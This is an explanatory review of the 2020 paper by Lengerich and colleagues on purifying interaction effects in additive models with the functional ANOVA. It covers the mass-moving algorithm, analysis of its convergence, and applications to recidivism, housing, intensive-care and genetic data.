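# Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA (Lengerich, Tan, Chang, Hooker and Caruana, 2020)

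## Why the same additive model can be read in contradictory ways

*Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA* (2020) is a paper on interpretable machine learning by Benjamin Lengerich of Carnegie Mellon University, Sarah Tan and Giles Hooker of Cornell University, Chun-Hao Chang of the University of Toronto and Rich Caruana of Microsoft Research. Lengerich did the work during an internship at Microsoft Research, and it appeared at AISTATS 2020, a conference on artificial intelligence and statistics. The paper concerns additive models, which people choose because they can read them. Lengerich and colleagues show that once such a model has terms for pairs of features, it can be written in many forms that give identical predictions but suggest opposite conclusions about what each feature does. They select one form by a fixed rule, the functional ANOVA decomposition, and give an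 algorithm that converts a trained tree-based model into it. A preprint, first posted in November 2019 and last revised in May 2020, differs from the conference paper in a few formulas and arguments.

A generalized additive model (GAM) predicts an outcome by adding an intercept and one function per feature. Trevor Hastie and Robert Tibshirani developed the class in the 1980s. Each function depends on a single feature, so a reader can plot it and see how the prediction moves as that feature changes. Such a term is a main effect. A plain GAM cannot express a case in which the effect of one feature depends on the value of another, and this costs it accuracy. Lou, Caruana and colleagues (2013), in *Accurate Intelligible Models with Pairwise Interactions*, therefore added a small number of terms that each depend on two features:

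g(E[y]) = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Here g is a link function, which puts the expected outcome on the scale of the sum (log odds, for a yes-or-no outcome). The two-feature terms are interaction effects, and a reader can view each one as a heat map. Lou and her colleagues named this class of models GA2M. Its best-known implementation is the Explainable Boosting Machine (EBM), which Nori, Jenkins and colleagues released as open-source software in *InterpretML* (2019). An EBM learns its terms by boosting, which adds up many small corrections. Each learned term is a lookup table, and to make a prediction the model looks up one entry per term and adds them.

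Caruana's group reads these models term by term because of a case in medicine. In *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015), Caruana, Lou and colleagues trained a GA2M on records of pneumonia patients and found that it predicted a lower risk of death for patients with asthma. The pattern was real because hospitals had sent asthmatic patients straight to intensive care, but it would be dangerous in a model used to decide whom to admit. Asthma had its own graph, so the researchers could spot the problem and propose deleting or redrawing the graph.

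That repair assumes that the effect of asthma is in the asthma graph. The pneumonia model also contained ten interaction terms, including a heat map of age against cancer. Caruana and colleagues read from it that risk rises with age in patients without cancer, and that among patients with cancer, the youngest have the highest risk. The model's predictions cannot determine whether the rise with age belongs to that heat map or to the separate curve for age, because any function of age can move from one to the other without changing the sum. Statisticians call this a failure of identifiability, meaning that the prediction function does not determine the individual terms.

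### Four sets of tables for one function

Lengerich and colleagues demonstrate the problem with four versions of a model that has two features, X1 and X2, each taking the value 0 or 1. The model consists of an intercept, a two-entry table for each feature and a four-entry table for the pair.

| Form of the interaction | Intercept | Each main effect, at 0 and at 1 | Interaction at (0,0), (0,1), (1,0), (1,1) |
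|---|---|---|---|
| AND-like | 0.25 | −0.25, +0.25 | 0, 0, 0, −1 |
| OR-like | −0.75 | +0.25, −0.25 | 0, +1, +1, +1 |
| XOR, not centred | −0.25 | 0, 0 | 0, +0.5, +0.5, 0 |
| XOR, centred | 0 | 0, 0 | −0.25, +0.25, +0.25, −0.25 |

AND is true when both inputs are 1, OR when at least one is, and XOR when exactly one is. The centred XOR version has nothing outside its interaction table, so that table is also the list of its outputs. The AND-like and OR-like versions reach the same outputs by a longer route:

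| X1, X2 | AND-like version | OR-like version | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0.25 − 0.25 − 0.25 + 0 | −0.75 + 0.25 + 0.25 + 0 | −0.25 |
| 0, 1 | 0.25 − 0.25 + 0.25 + 0 | −0.75 + 0.25 − 0.25 + 1 | +0.25 |
| 1, 0 | 0.25 + 0.25 − 0.25 + 0 | −0.75 − 0.25 + 0.25 + 1 | +0.25 |
| 1, 1 | 0.25 + 0.25 + 0.25 − 1 | −0.75 − 0.25 − 0.25 + 1 | −0.25 |

An analyst reading the AND-like tables would report that each feature raises the outcome and that having both cancels the gain. The same analyst reading the OR-like tables would report that each feature lowers the outcome, with a large increase when at least one is present. From the XOR tables, the analyst might infer that neither feature has any effect alone. No test on data could favour one report over another, because all three sets of tables give the same prediction in every cell.

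The reason is that AND and OR are both XOR with main effects added. Let XOR stand for +1 when the inputs differ and −1 when they match. Then, in the revised version, Lengerich and colleagues write:

AND = 0.25 + 0.5(X1 − 0.5) + 0.5(X2 − 0.5) − 0.25 XOR

OR = 0.75 + 0.5(X1 − 0.5) + 0.5(X2 − 0.5) + 0.25 XOR

The conference version swaps the AND and OR labels on these two formulas. Substituting X1 = X2 = 1 and then X1 = 1, X2 = 0 confirms that the revised labels are right. The paper concludes that the two operations have an identical interaction effect. Strictly, the effects are equal in size and opposite in sign. They agree fully in the tables above because the AND-like table contains −1 where AND is true, which reverses the sign of its interaction effect.

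Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2018) had already found, in *Axiomatic Interpretability for Multiclass Additive Models*, that a naive reading of an additive model's plots can lead to false conclusions when the model chooses among more than two classes. They corrected the models after training without loss of accuracy. In the two-feature example, one interaction term is enough to make the plots misleading, even without extra classes.

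### A product term and its movable origin

With continuous features, the usual way to include an interaction in a regression is to multiply the features:

Y = a + bX1 + cX2 + dX1X2

This model looks safe. Given enough varied data there is only one best value for each of the four coefficients, so they are identifiable. But b is the slope of X1 at the point where X2 equals zero, and the zero of a scale is often arbitrary, as it is for temperature in Celsius. Lengerich and colleagues make the choice of origin explicit with two free numbers, α and β:

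Y = (a − dαβ) + (b + dβ)X1 + (c + dα)X2 + d(X1 − α)(X2 − β)

Multiplying out the last term recovers the original equation for every α and β. The coefficient of X1 is now b + dβ, which is the slope of Y in X1 when X2 = β. If a = 0 and b = c = d = 1, then setting α = β = 0 gives Y = X1 + X2 + X1X2, which has two main effects and an interaction of equal weight. Setting α = β = −1 writes the same model as Y = (X1 + 1)(X2 + 1) − 1, which has an interaction but no main effects.

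The same shift changes how important the interaction seems. If X1 and X2 are independent standard normal variables, the variance of Y is 3 wherever the origin lies, but the variance of the interaction term (X1 − α)(X2 − β) is 1 + α² + β². The interaction's share is therefore one third at α = β = 0, one half at α = β = −0.5 and the whole at α = β = −1. A statement such as "the interaction explains a third of the variance" depends on the choice of α and β, which cannot be determined from the predictions.

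Centring does not settle the choice of α and β. It measures each feature from its mean and requires the interaction term to average zero, so that the intercept equals the mean outcome. If the features are uncorrelated, α = β = 0 meets these requirements. If they have unit variance and correlation ρ, the average of (X1 − α)(X2 − β) is ρ + αβ, so centring requires αβ = −ρ, which many pairs of values satisfy. With ρ = 0.5 and the coefficients above, one such pair is α = −1 and β = 0.5, which gives X1 a slope of 1.5 and X2 a slope of zero. Swapping the two values also satisfies the equation, but gives X1 a slope of zero and X2 a slope of 1.5. A positive ρ forces α and β to have opposite signs, so no solution treats the two features alike.

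Some of this freedom exists even when the features are uncorrelated. When ρ is zero, the condition αβ = 0 holds for α = 0 and any β, so an analyst can still give X1 any slope and keep every term centred. The problem is easier to see with correlated features because uncorrelated ones have an obvious default, α = β = 0. The conference version states only that mean-centring does not solve the problem and leaves the argument to its supplement. Both versions settle the choice with the functional ANOVA, which keeps the variance of the interaction terms as small as possible.

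### Earlier remedies

Centring was already standard practice in this line of work. Lou and colleagues required every term of a GA2M to have mean zero, and Caruana and colleagues subtracted the mean from every graph in the pneumonia model "to make models identifiable and modular". This is enough for a model with only main effects, where the only way to change the terms without changing the predictions is to add a constant to one curve and subtract it from the intercept. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2022) note in *pureGAM* that zero means then make the best-fitting model unique. Centring is not enough once the model has an interaction term, because an entire curve can be moved into the interaction without changing the predictions.

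Centring the terms merges only two of the four Boolean versions, the two XOR ones. Suppose the four input combinations are equally common. The AND-like table has mean −0.25. Moving that mean to the intercept makes the intercept zero and leaves +0.25 in three cells and −0.75 in the cell (1,1). The same operation on the OR-like version also makes the intercept zero, and leaves −0.75 in the cell (0,0) and +0.25 elsewhere. Every term in these two versions and in the centred XOR version now averages zero, but switching X1 from 0 to 1 still appears to add 0.5, subtract 0.5 or do nothing, depending on which version the reader has.

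A stricter rule, that each row and each column of the interaction table must sum to zero, leaves only one way to decompose this example. Effect coding, a way of turning categories into numbers for a regression, satisfies this rule. Ordinary dummy coding represents a Boolean feature as 0 or 1, so the product of two features is 1 only where both are 1, which is AND. For the outputs above, it gives an intercept of −0.25, slopes of 0.5 and a product coefficient of −1. Effect coding uses −1 and +1, so the product is the XOR pattern with its sign reversed. For the same outputs, both slopes are zero and the product coefficient is −0.25. Lengerich and colleagues point out that effect coding matches the functional ANOVA exactly when every combination of values gets the same weight. However, effect coding does not directly handle continuous features, and it gives a combination that almost never occurs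 the same weight as a common one.

Yu, Bien and Tibshirani (2019) proposed another remedy in *Reluctant Interaction Modeling*: "one should prefer a main effect over an interaction if all else is equal". They argue that main effects are easier to interpret and far fewer, which saves computation when there are billions of candidate interactions. In one of their examples, Y = X1 + X2 + X1X2, where X1 and X2 indicate whether events A and B happen, and A almost never happens without B. The product is then nearly the same as X1, so 2X1 + X2 predicts almost as well with no interaction. Their method, sprinter, first fits the main effects, then looks for interactions that correlate with the residuals, and finally fits the main effects and selected interactions together. *Univariate-Guided Interaction Modeling* (2025) observes that this preference for main effects is a weaker assumption than the older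 hierarchy rule, which admits an interaction only if its features already appear as main effects.

In the conference version, Lengerich and colleagues object that reluctance does not solve the identifiability problem, because it would rule out both XOR forms and could not choose between the AND-like and OR-like ones. This is a fair reading of the slogan, since the XOR forms put everything into the interaction, but it is less fair to the mathematics behind it. Yu and colleagues also define a "pure" interaction as what remains of a product after subtracting its best linear approximation by the main effects. For two independent Boolean features, each equally likely to be 0 or 1, that approximation to X1X2 is 0.5X1 + 0.5X2 − 0.25. Subtracting it cancels the slopes of 0.5 in the dummy-coded model and leaves the centred XOR table, which is the form Lengerich and colleagues prefer. The revised version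 of their paper omits the objection.

One remaining limit is that the approximation is linear, so a curved main effect can stay hidden in the interaction unless the analyst adds squares or other functions of single features by hand, an extension that Yu and his co-authors mention. Sun and colleagues therefore describe the functional ANOVA's condition, which covers functions of any shape, as a generalization of reluctance. A second limit is that sprinter uses reluctance to choose which interactions enter the model, but its last step fits the original products instead of their purified versions, so the main-effect coefficients still depend on where each feature has its zero.

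## The rule that fixes the split and the algorithm that applies it

The functional ANOVA writes a function of d features as a constant, plus a function of each feature, plus a function of each pair, and so on up to one function of all the features together:

F(X) = f₀ + Σ fᵢ(Xᵢ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(Xᵢ, Xⱼ) + … + f₁…d(X₁, …, X_d)

ANOVA stands for analysis of variance, which divides the variation in an outcome among its sources. Conditions on the terms determine the split, because all four Boolean models above fit the formula alone. These conditions involve means, so they need a weighting w, which gives a probability to each combination of feature values.

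Wassily Hoeffding introduced the decomposition in 1948 for independent variables. Chastaing, Gamboa and Prieur (2011), in *Generalized Hoeffding-Sobol Decomposition for Dependent Variables*, trace it to his article *A class of statistics with asymptotically normal distribution*, while Lengerich and colleagues cite a different article of his from the same year. With independent features, every term has an explicit formula. For two features, where E[F | X1] is the mean of F at a given value of X1:

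f₁ = E[F | X1] − E[F]

f₂ = E[F | X2] − E[F]

f₁₂ = F − E[F | X1] − E[F | X2] + E[F]

These terms are uncorrelated, so their variances add up to the variance of F. The formulas fail when the features are dependent. The mean of F at a given X1 then also reflects the values of X2 that usually occur with it, so X1 can receive a main effect even if F does not depend on X1.

Charles Stone found a condition that works when the inputs are dependent in 1994, and Jianhua Huang stated it explicitly in 1998, according to *Generalized Functional ANOVA* (Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues, 2026). In 2007 Giles Hooker, later a co-author of the purification paper, recast the decomposition as a constrained optimization problem, which is the version Lengerich and colleagues use.

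### Hierarchical orthogonality

Let u be a set of features and f_u the term that depends on them. The condition is:

E[f_u(X_u) · g(X_v)] = 0 for every smaller set v inside u and every function g

This means that a term is uncorrelated with any function of only some of its features. An equivalent condition, which is easier to check, is that the weighted mean of f_u over any one feature in u is zero when the other features in u are held fixed. The condition is called hierarchical because it compares a term only with terms on subsets of its own features. It makes f₁₂ orthogonal to f₁ and f₂, but f₁ and f₂ may still correlate with each other. With dependent features, the variances of the terms therefore no longer add up to the total variance, so Chastaing and colleagues include covariances to make up the difference.

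For a binned model, the condition becomes a statement about rows and columns. Let T be an interaction table with a row for each bin of X1 and a column for each bin of X2, and let wᵢⱼ be the weight of a cell. Then:

Σⱼ wᵢⱼ Tᵢⱼ = 0 for every row i, and Σᵢ wᵢⱼ Tᵢⱼ = 0 for every column j

The row condition follows from choosing a g that equals 1 in row i and 0 in all others. Any function of X1 is a combination of such functions, so it is enough to check each row, and the same holds for the columns. With equal weights, these conditions are the rule behind effect coding. In a two-by-two table, they allow only one shape, the XOR pattern with each cell divided by its weight, which is why Lengerich and colleagues write that a purified interaction is always a "weighted XOR".

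The condition also makes the interaction as small as possible. Suppose an analyst moves some additive function g(X1, X2) = a(X1) + b(X2) back into a purified interaction f₁₂. Because f₁₂ is orthogonal to both parts of g, the cross term disappears:

E[(f₁₂ + g)²] = E[f₁₂²] + E[g²]

Any such move makes the interaction larger. The intercept and main effects together are therefore the best additive approximation, by weighted least squares, to a function of two features, and the interaction is the residual. This approximation can be curved, unlike the linear one used by Yu and colleagues.

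The difference matters for the product model Y = X1 + X2 + X1X2. Lengerich and colleagues describe the functional ANOVA as implicitly choosing the two origins α and β. This is accurate for independent standard normal features, where the choice is α = β = 0. If the features are jointly normal with correlation 0.5, no choice of origins satisfies the condition, because the mean of X1X2 at a given X1 is 0.5X1², which is a curve. The decomposition is then:

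f₀ = 0.5

f₁ = X1 + 0.4(X1² − 1), and the same for f₂ with X2

f₁₂ = X1X2 − 0.4X1² − 0.4X2² + 0.3

At a fixed X1, the mean of X2² is 0.25X1² + 0.75. Substituting this value confirms that f₁₂ averages zero at that X1. The variance of f₁₂ is 0.45, compared with 1.25 for X1X2. The two features also receive identical main effects, which centring alone could not produce.

Chastaing and colleagues slip back into centring when they use the same function as a test case with correlated features. They give the interaction as X1X2 minus its mean. But X1X2 is always zero when X1 = 0, so their term is a negative constant there, whereas their own condition requires it to average zero. Their numerical method assigned 17% of the variance to the interaction, compared with 22% from their formula. They attribute the difference to estimation error, but a pure interaction would also have a smaller variance than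 their formula implies.

### What counts as a pure interaction

Lengerich and colleagues define pure interaction effects as variance in the outcome "which cannot be described by fewer variables". Formally, they are the functions f_u that minimize

∫ (Σ g_u(X_u) − E[Y | X])² p(X) dX

over all choices of g_u, subject to E[f_u(X_u) | X_v] = 0 for every smaller set v inside u. Here p is the true distribution of the features. The sum includes a term for all features together, which could reproduce E[Y | X] by itself, so the squared error can always reach zero. The constraint is what selects one decomposition.

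This definition concerns the real outcome, but the algorithm works on a trained model, so the terms it produces always describe the model. They describe pure interactions in the world only to the extent that the model matches E[Y | X] and the chosen weighting matches p.

The definition also needs the decomposition to be unique. If X1 and X2 are always equal, any function of one is a function of the other, and no rule of this kind can divide an effect between them. Chastaing and colleagues proved uniqueness under a condition that excludes such cases. The joint density must be at least a fixed fraction of what it would be if the groups were independent, for every division of the features into two groups. In a finite table for two features, this means that if a row and a column each have positive weight, the cell where they meet must too. *Understanding black-box models with dependent inputs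 through a generalization of Hoeffding's decomposition* (2023) replaces this condition with two weaker assumptions, which rule out perfect functional dependence and degenerate statistical dependence.

### Moving mass from table to table

Lengerich and colleagues call their algorithm mass-moving. It starts from lookup tables, which an EBM already has. Boosted trees need a conversion first. In a tree of depth two, each path from the root to a leaf tests at most two features, so each leaf belongs to the table of one pair or of a single feature. The cut points of all the trees together define the bins. Each leaf adds its value to every cell that its path covers, and summing over the trees gives one table for each pair. The algorithm then works as follows:

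1. Start with the tables that involve the most features.
2. In a table for two features, compute the weighted mean of each row, subtract it from every cell in the row, and add it to the entry for that row in the main effect of X1.
3. Do the same for each column and the main effect of X2.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until every row and column has mean zero.
5. When all interaction tables are finished, subtract the weighted mean of each main effect and add it to the intercept.

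Predictions never change, because the algorithm adds the amount it subtracts from a row to the main-effect entry for that row. The order in step 1 matters because purifying a three-feature table adds mass to the pair tables. If the algorithm had purified the pair tables first, it would have to purify them again.

The mean in step 2 is

mᵢ = Σⱼ wᵢⱼ Tᵢⱼ / Σⱼ wᵢⱼ

where wᵢⱼ is the total weight of the cell across all values of the other features. Equation (10) in both versions of the paper omits the denominator, though the convergence proof in the revised version includes it. A programmer who followed the printed equation would remove only part of each mean: a row with half of the total weight would keep half of its mean. Repetition would still lead to the same final tables, but it would take longer.

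The AND function shows the whole procedure. All of its content starts in the interaction table, and the four combinations have equal weight:

| After | Intercept | X1 at 0, 1 | X2 at 0, 1 | Interaction at (0,0), (0,1), (1,0), (1,1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 1 |
| Moving row means | 0 | 0, 0.5 | 0, 0 | 0, 0, −0.5, +0.5 |
| Moving column means | 0 | 0, 0.5 | −0.25, +0.25 | +0.25, −0.25, −0.25, +0.25 |
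| Centring main effects | 0.25 | −0.25, +0.25 | −0.25, +0.25 | +0.25, −0.25, −0.25, +0.25 |

After the column step, the row means are still zero, so one pass is enough. For OR, which starts with 0, 1, 1, 1, the same steps give an intercept of 0.75, the same main effects, and an interaction of the same size but opposite sign.

Lengerich and colleagues derive two corollaries from the uniqueness of the decomposition. The first is that reordering the rows or columns of a table does not change its purified values. Categories such as blood types can therefore be numbered in any order, and the algorithm can process rows and columns in any order.

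The second corollary is that purification is linear, so if several models use the same bins and weighting, purifying their average gives the same result as averaging their purified versions. This is useful for bagging, which averages models trained on random resamples of the data. Linearity also explains what happens to the AND-like model in the first table of the report. Its interaction table is −1 times AND, so purification adds −0.25 to the intercept and subtracts 0.25(−1, +1) from each main effect. These amounts cancel the model's original intercept and main effects, leaving only the centred XOR.

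### How quickly it converges

The paper measures progress by the unpurified mass M, which is the average absolute row mean plus the average absolute column mean. Theorem 1 states that if the weights are equal within each row, M is zero after one pass over rows and columns. (The conference version states this for t ≥ 2 and the revised version for t > 2, where t counts row steps and column steps separately.) The equal-weight condition is stricter than necessary, because one pass is enough whenever the two features are independent under w. If wᵢⱼ = aᵢbⱼ, subtracting the column means from a table with zero row means leaves every row mean at zero.

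Theorem 2 is meant to cover all other weightings. It states that the unpurified mass M falls from its starting value M⁰ to ε or below after log₂(M⁰/ε) steps, which amounts to halving M at each step. The proof in the revised version argues only that M halves over every two steps, which make up one full pass.

Neither rate holds in general, as a small calculation shows. Take two Boolean features that agree 90% of the time, with weights of 0.45 for (0,0) and (1,1) and 0.05 for (0,1) and (1,0). Let both rows of the interaction table be (1, −1). The table depends on X2 alone, so the correct result is a main effect of +1 and −1 for X2, and nothing for X1 or the interaction. Starting with the rows, the algorithm does the following:

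| After | X1 at 0 | X2 at 0 | Remaining mean, in absolute value |
|---|---|---|---|
| First row step | 0.8 | 0 | 0.36 (columns) |
| First column step | 0.8 | 0.36 | 0.288 (rows) |
| Second row step | 0.512 | 0.36 | 0.2304 (columns) |
| Second column step | 0.512 | 0.5904 | 0.1843 (rows) |
| Limit | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The entries at 1 are the negatives of those at 0. Between the first and second row steps, the column means fall from 0.36 to 0.2304. This is a factor of 0.64 for a full pass, but according to the proof it should be at most 0.5. M starts at 0.8 + 1 = 1.8, so by the theorem's formula it should also be at most 1.8/8 = 0.225 after three steps, but it is 0.2304.

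The proof's error is in one inequality, which replaces a sum over all rows except one with a sum over all rows. The proof has already assumed that the table has mean zero, which makes the larger sum zero. If the inequality were true, every table would be pure after one pass.

The algorithm still converges because it alternates between two projections. Subtracting the row means projects a table onto the set of tables with zero row means, and subtracting the column means projects it onto the set with zero column means. John von Neumann showed that alternating between two such projections leads to a point in both sets. *Gibbs Sampling, Exponential Families and Orthogonal Polynomials* (2008) connects his result to alternating conditional means, which the row and column steps compute.

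The speed depends on the angle between the two sets. *The rate of linear convergence of the Douglas-Rachford algorithm for subspaces* (2013) gives the factor for a full pass as the squared cosine of this angle. *The rate of convergence in the method of alternating projections* (2010) credits the proof that this rate is exact to Aronszajn and to Kayalar and Weinert. For two features, the cosine is their maximal correlation, which is the highest correlation between any function of one and any function of the other. In the Boolean example the maximal correlation is 0.8, so the factor is 0.8² = 0.64. *Convergence Rates of Two-Component MCMC Samplers* (2020) derives the same factor for a sampling method that alternates between two variables.

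Each pass is therefore guaranteed to at least halve the remaining error only if the maximal correlation is at most about 0.71. At a correlation of 0.5, a pass leaves at most a quarter of the error. At 0.95, it can leave 90%, and reducing the error a thousandfold can take 68 passes.

Lengerich and colleagues also tested the algorithm's speed in simulations. They filled tables with random draws from a normal distribution and used either uniform or random weights, repeating each setting 100 times. Uniform weights needed one iteration, consistent with Theorem 1. With random weights, the first iteration moved almost all of the mass, and a few more moved the rest. They conclude that the method can scale to large models. However, drawing weights independently for each cell makes the two features nearly unrelated when the table is large, which is the easy case for the algorithm. The simulations do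 not cover pairs such as latitude and longitude in California, where the population lies along a diagonal.

When convergence is slow, stopping early can leave a false main effect. After one full pass in the Boolean example, X1 appears to have an effect of ±0.8 and X2 one of ±0.36, although the model does not use X1. The effect of X1 falls below 0.01 only in the eleventh pass. If the algorithm had started with the columns, it would have finished in one step. The order of rows and columns does not change the final result, but it can change the result of an early stop, so an implementation that stops at a tolerance needs a strict one.

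For a single pair of features, the algorithm is nearly the same as that of Chastaing and colleagues, which Lengerich and colleagues cite as an example of earlier methods that, unlike theirs, optimize basis functions. Chastaing and colleagues also alternate between the two main effects, setting each to the conditional mean of what remains after subtracting the other, and they show that this converges if neither feature is a function of the other. They have to estimate the conditional means from data by local regression. In a tree-based model, the function is constant within each bin, so Lengerich and colleagues' algorithm can compute the means exactly from the table once it has the weights.

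The main effects are a weighted least-squares fit, so they can also be found without iteration. For a table with m rows and n columns, this means solving one linear system with m + n − 1 unknowns, however strongly the features are related. Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Functional ANOVA Decomposition for Categorical Inputs Models*, give a linear system for any number of categorical features, including all higher-order interactions. It has a single solution when every combination of categories has positive probability. They put the practical limit for the full system at about 10,000 combinations, which 14 Boolean features exceed.

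## What purification changes in trained models

Lengerich and colleagues applied their algorithm to two kinds of additive model. The first is built with XGBoost, a popular library for boosted trees. Trees with a single split add up to a model with main effects only, called XGB in the paper. Trees of depth two add up to a model with pairwise interactions, called XGB2. XGB2 fits all its effects together, and its training does not favour a main effect over an interaction that can represent the same effect. The second kind is GA2M, in the InterpretML implementation. GA2M fits the main effects first and then fits interactions to what the main effects leave unexplained, so there is less for purification to move. With no interactions, this model is called GAM.

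A depth-two tree can put all of the AND function in the interaction table, whereas a two-stage fit with equal weights produces the purified form directly.

In an ideal case, a two-stage fit leaves nothing to purify. The residual of the best additive fit under squared error averages zero at every value of each feature, so a single interaction fitted exactly to that residual does too.

Real GA2Ms fall short of this for several reasons. Boosting stops before the fit is exact, and a model usually has several interactions whose features are related to each other. Also, for a yes-or-no outcome, the residuals are differences in probability, while the tables contain log odds. Lengerich and colleagues report that purification improves GA2M's main effects "on average", but do not say by how much.

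### Recidivism, house prices and intensive care

COMPAS predicts whether defendants will reoffend, and courts use it to guide bail decisions. In 2016 the news organization ProPublica released COMPAS scores and records for defendants in Broward County, Florida, and analysts have disagreed since about whether the scores are biased. Lengerich and colleagues trained additive models to predict actual recidivism and, separately, the COMPAS score. Models of the score imitate COMPAS in a form that an auditor can read. Many main effects in XGB had the opposite sign to those in GAM, GA2M and purified XGB2, which were much more consistent with one another.

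An auditor who wants to know whether a characteristic raises or lowers the score would therefore get different answers from different models. It is less clear how much of this is due to purification. XGB has no interactions, so it has nothing to purify except constants. Its disagreement with GAM, a model of the same form, must come from the training method or from the centring of the curves. Comparing XGB with purified XGB2 does not isolate the effect of purification either, because the two models also differ in tree depth. A cleaner test would compare the same XGB2 model before and after purification, but the paper reports only that purification changed the main effects significantly. The paper is also inconsistent about the weighting, first stating that it occasionally changes the sign of an effect and then that it changes only the strength.

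The second data set comes from the 1990 US census, and the task is to predict the median house price in each Californian district. In an unpurified XGB2 model, the heat map for latitude and longitude put the most expensive homes in the Pacific Ocean. Lengerich and colleagues attribute this problem to the influence of the Los Angeles and San Francisco areas, and it disappeared after purification.

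Geography could explain this. Los Angeles is at about 34° north and San Francisco at about 122° west, and these two lines cross in the ocean. If the table raises prices at the latitude of Los Angeles and at the longitude of San Francisco, the two increases add up where the lines cross, and there is no housing data there to correct the error. Each increase depends on only one coordinate, so purification moves it to a main effect. This corrects the heat map but leaves the model's predictions unchanged, including any high prices it predicted in the ocean.

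The third data set, MIMIC-III, contains laboratory tests and outcomes for patients in intensive care, and the models predict death during the hospital stay. Purification barely changed the age curve of GA2M but noticeably changed that of XGB2. Blood urea nitrogen, a waste product that builds up when the kidneys work poorly, takes part in many interactions, and its curve changed clearly even in GA2M. Fitting main effects first had therefore not kept them out of the interactions. The shape of the purified curve near a value of 50 also depended on the weighting.

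Most of this evidence consists of plots. Lengerich and colleagues do not report how much of each model's variance moved, or test whether people draw better conclusions from purified graphs. Accuracy cannot show whether the purified graphs are better, because the predictions are identical, and none of the three data sets has known correct main effects to compare the graphs with. The conference version mentions a check on simulated data in which the algorithm recovered the true decomposition, which supports the algorithm's correctness but does not show that its output is useful to a reader.

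### Why purified curves can be more jagged

Purified main effects were sometimes less smooth than the originals. Purification doesn't change the model's predictions, so Lengerich and colleagues reason that the roughness must already have been in the interaction tables. They infer that tree-based models tend to learn high-variance interactions, and that regularizing these interactions (penalizing complicated or extreme values during training) could improve accuracy. In preliminary work, they simplified main effects after purification, which sometimes made the model modestly more accurate on test data.

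The explanation fits how the algorithm works. An interaction table divides the data into many small cells, so its entries are noisy, and some of that noise remains in the row means that purification moves to the main effect. A feature with several interactions receives row means from all of them. If ten tables contribute independent noise of equal size, the standard deviation of the total is about three times that of one table. This may partly explain why the main effect of blood urea nitrogen changed so much. However, purification does not separate noise from a real but irregular effect, so a jagged curve is a reason to check the model on new data before smoothing the curve.

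### Gene interactions in random forests

Purification can also change how we interpret simulations in which researchers choose the interactions themselves. In *Do little interactions get lost in dark random forests?*, Wright, Ziegler and König (2016) simulated genetic data to test whether random forests, which average many decision trees, can reveal interactions between genes. Their variables were single nucleotide polymorphisms (SNPs), positions at which people's DNA differs by one letter. They distinguished between capturing an interaction, which means ranking the variables involved as important, and detecting it, which means identifying that those variables interact.

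One importance measure captured the interacting variables in most scenarios, but other variables with their own effects masked them. Measures designed for pairs of variables detected few interactions. Wright and colleagues report that, in almost all scenarios, the detection rate was higher for a model with only marginal effects, in which each variable acts separately, than for one with an interaction.

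Lengerich and colleagues rewrote the five models that generated the data. The first three columns of numbers contain the original coefficients, and the last three contain the purified ones:

| Generator | SNP1 | SNP2 | Product | Pure SNP1 | Pure SNP2 | XOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interaction only | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Modifier SNP | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.25 |
| No interaction | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
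| Redundant | 1 | 1 | −1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.25 |
| Synergistic | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.25 |

Purification adds half of the product's coefficient to each main effect. (If XOR is +1 when the inputs differ, as defined earlier, the signs in the last column should be reversed, but the sizes are correct.) The pure interaction is the same size in all four generators that have one, while the main effects range from 0.5 to 1.5. Even the "interaction only" model has main effects, and those of the synergistic model are three times as large. Lengerich and colleagues conclude that when interactions are equally strong, random forests more readily recover those whose variables have strong main effects. They consider this a more optimistic reading of the results.

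It is more optimistic about capturing interactions than about detecting them. In the purified table, the generator without an interaction has main effects of 1, twice those of the "interaction only" generator. If the measures for pairs respond mainly to main effects, this would explain why they gave higher detection rates when there was no interaction to detect. In that case, purification helps explain the pessimistic finding but does not overturn it. Lengerich and colleagues reinterpreted the published results and did not train new forests.

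The purified coefficients also depend on how common the variants are. The table codes each SNP as 0 or 1, which fits the models of Wright and colleagues, who define them by the odds ratio for a variant at the first SNP only, at the second only or at both. The table also gives all four combinations equal weight. This is harder to justify, because Wright and colleagues varied the minor allele frequency, the share of the rarer DNA letter at a position. If the SNPs are independent, the pure main effect of SNP1 is b + dμ, where b is its original coefficient, d is the coefficient of the product of the two SNPs and μ is the mean of SNP2. With equal weights, μ is 0.5, which means that half of all people carry the variant. Because each person has two copies of the position, this requires a minor allele frequency of about 0.29 under random mating.

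At a frequency of 0.1, only 19% of people carry the variant. The main effects are then 0.19 for "interaction only", 0.81 for "redundant" and 1.19 for "synergistic". The first two are no longer equal, and the third is about six times the first, instead of three times. Counting copies of the variant as 0, 1 or 2 gives almost the same numbers, because the mean is then 0.2. The main effects therefore depend on the frequencies, but the pure interactions are equal in size across the four generators at any frequency, because the product's coefficient is 1 or −1 in each.

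### Use in current software

InterpretML offers purification as a separate function, *purify*. According to its documentation, the function takes an interaction table and a table of weights, and returns the purified table, the main effects it removed, and an intercept. By default, it processes the dimensions in random order to avoid the bias that could come from always starting with the same one, and continues until the purity stops improving.

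The function works on one table at a time, so the user must add the removed effects to the model's own curves. The effects and the curves can have different resolutions, because InterpretML's *ExplainableBoostingRegressor* by default allows up to 1,024 bins for a main effect but only 64 per feature in an interaction. A fitted EBM stores the total sample weight in each bin of each term, and the user can pass these totals to the function as weights.

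The same documentation lists no setting or method for purification, and InterpretML's *Explainable Boosting Machine* does not mention it in its account of training. Analysts should therefore assume that an EBM's graphs are unpurified unless someone has called the function. This matters more now than when the paper appeared, because EBMs had no interactions by default until January 2021, according to InterpretML's *Recent Releases of interpret*. The purification code was in a research folder until June 2024, when version 0.6.2 moved it to the public utilities and extended it to models with more than two classes and to higher-order interactions. The notes for version 0.7.7, which InterpretML (2026) released in March, list no change to the purification code.

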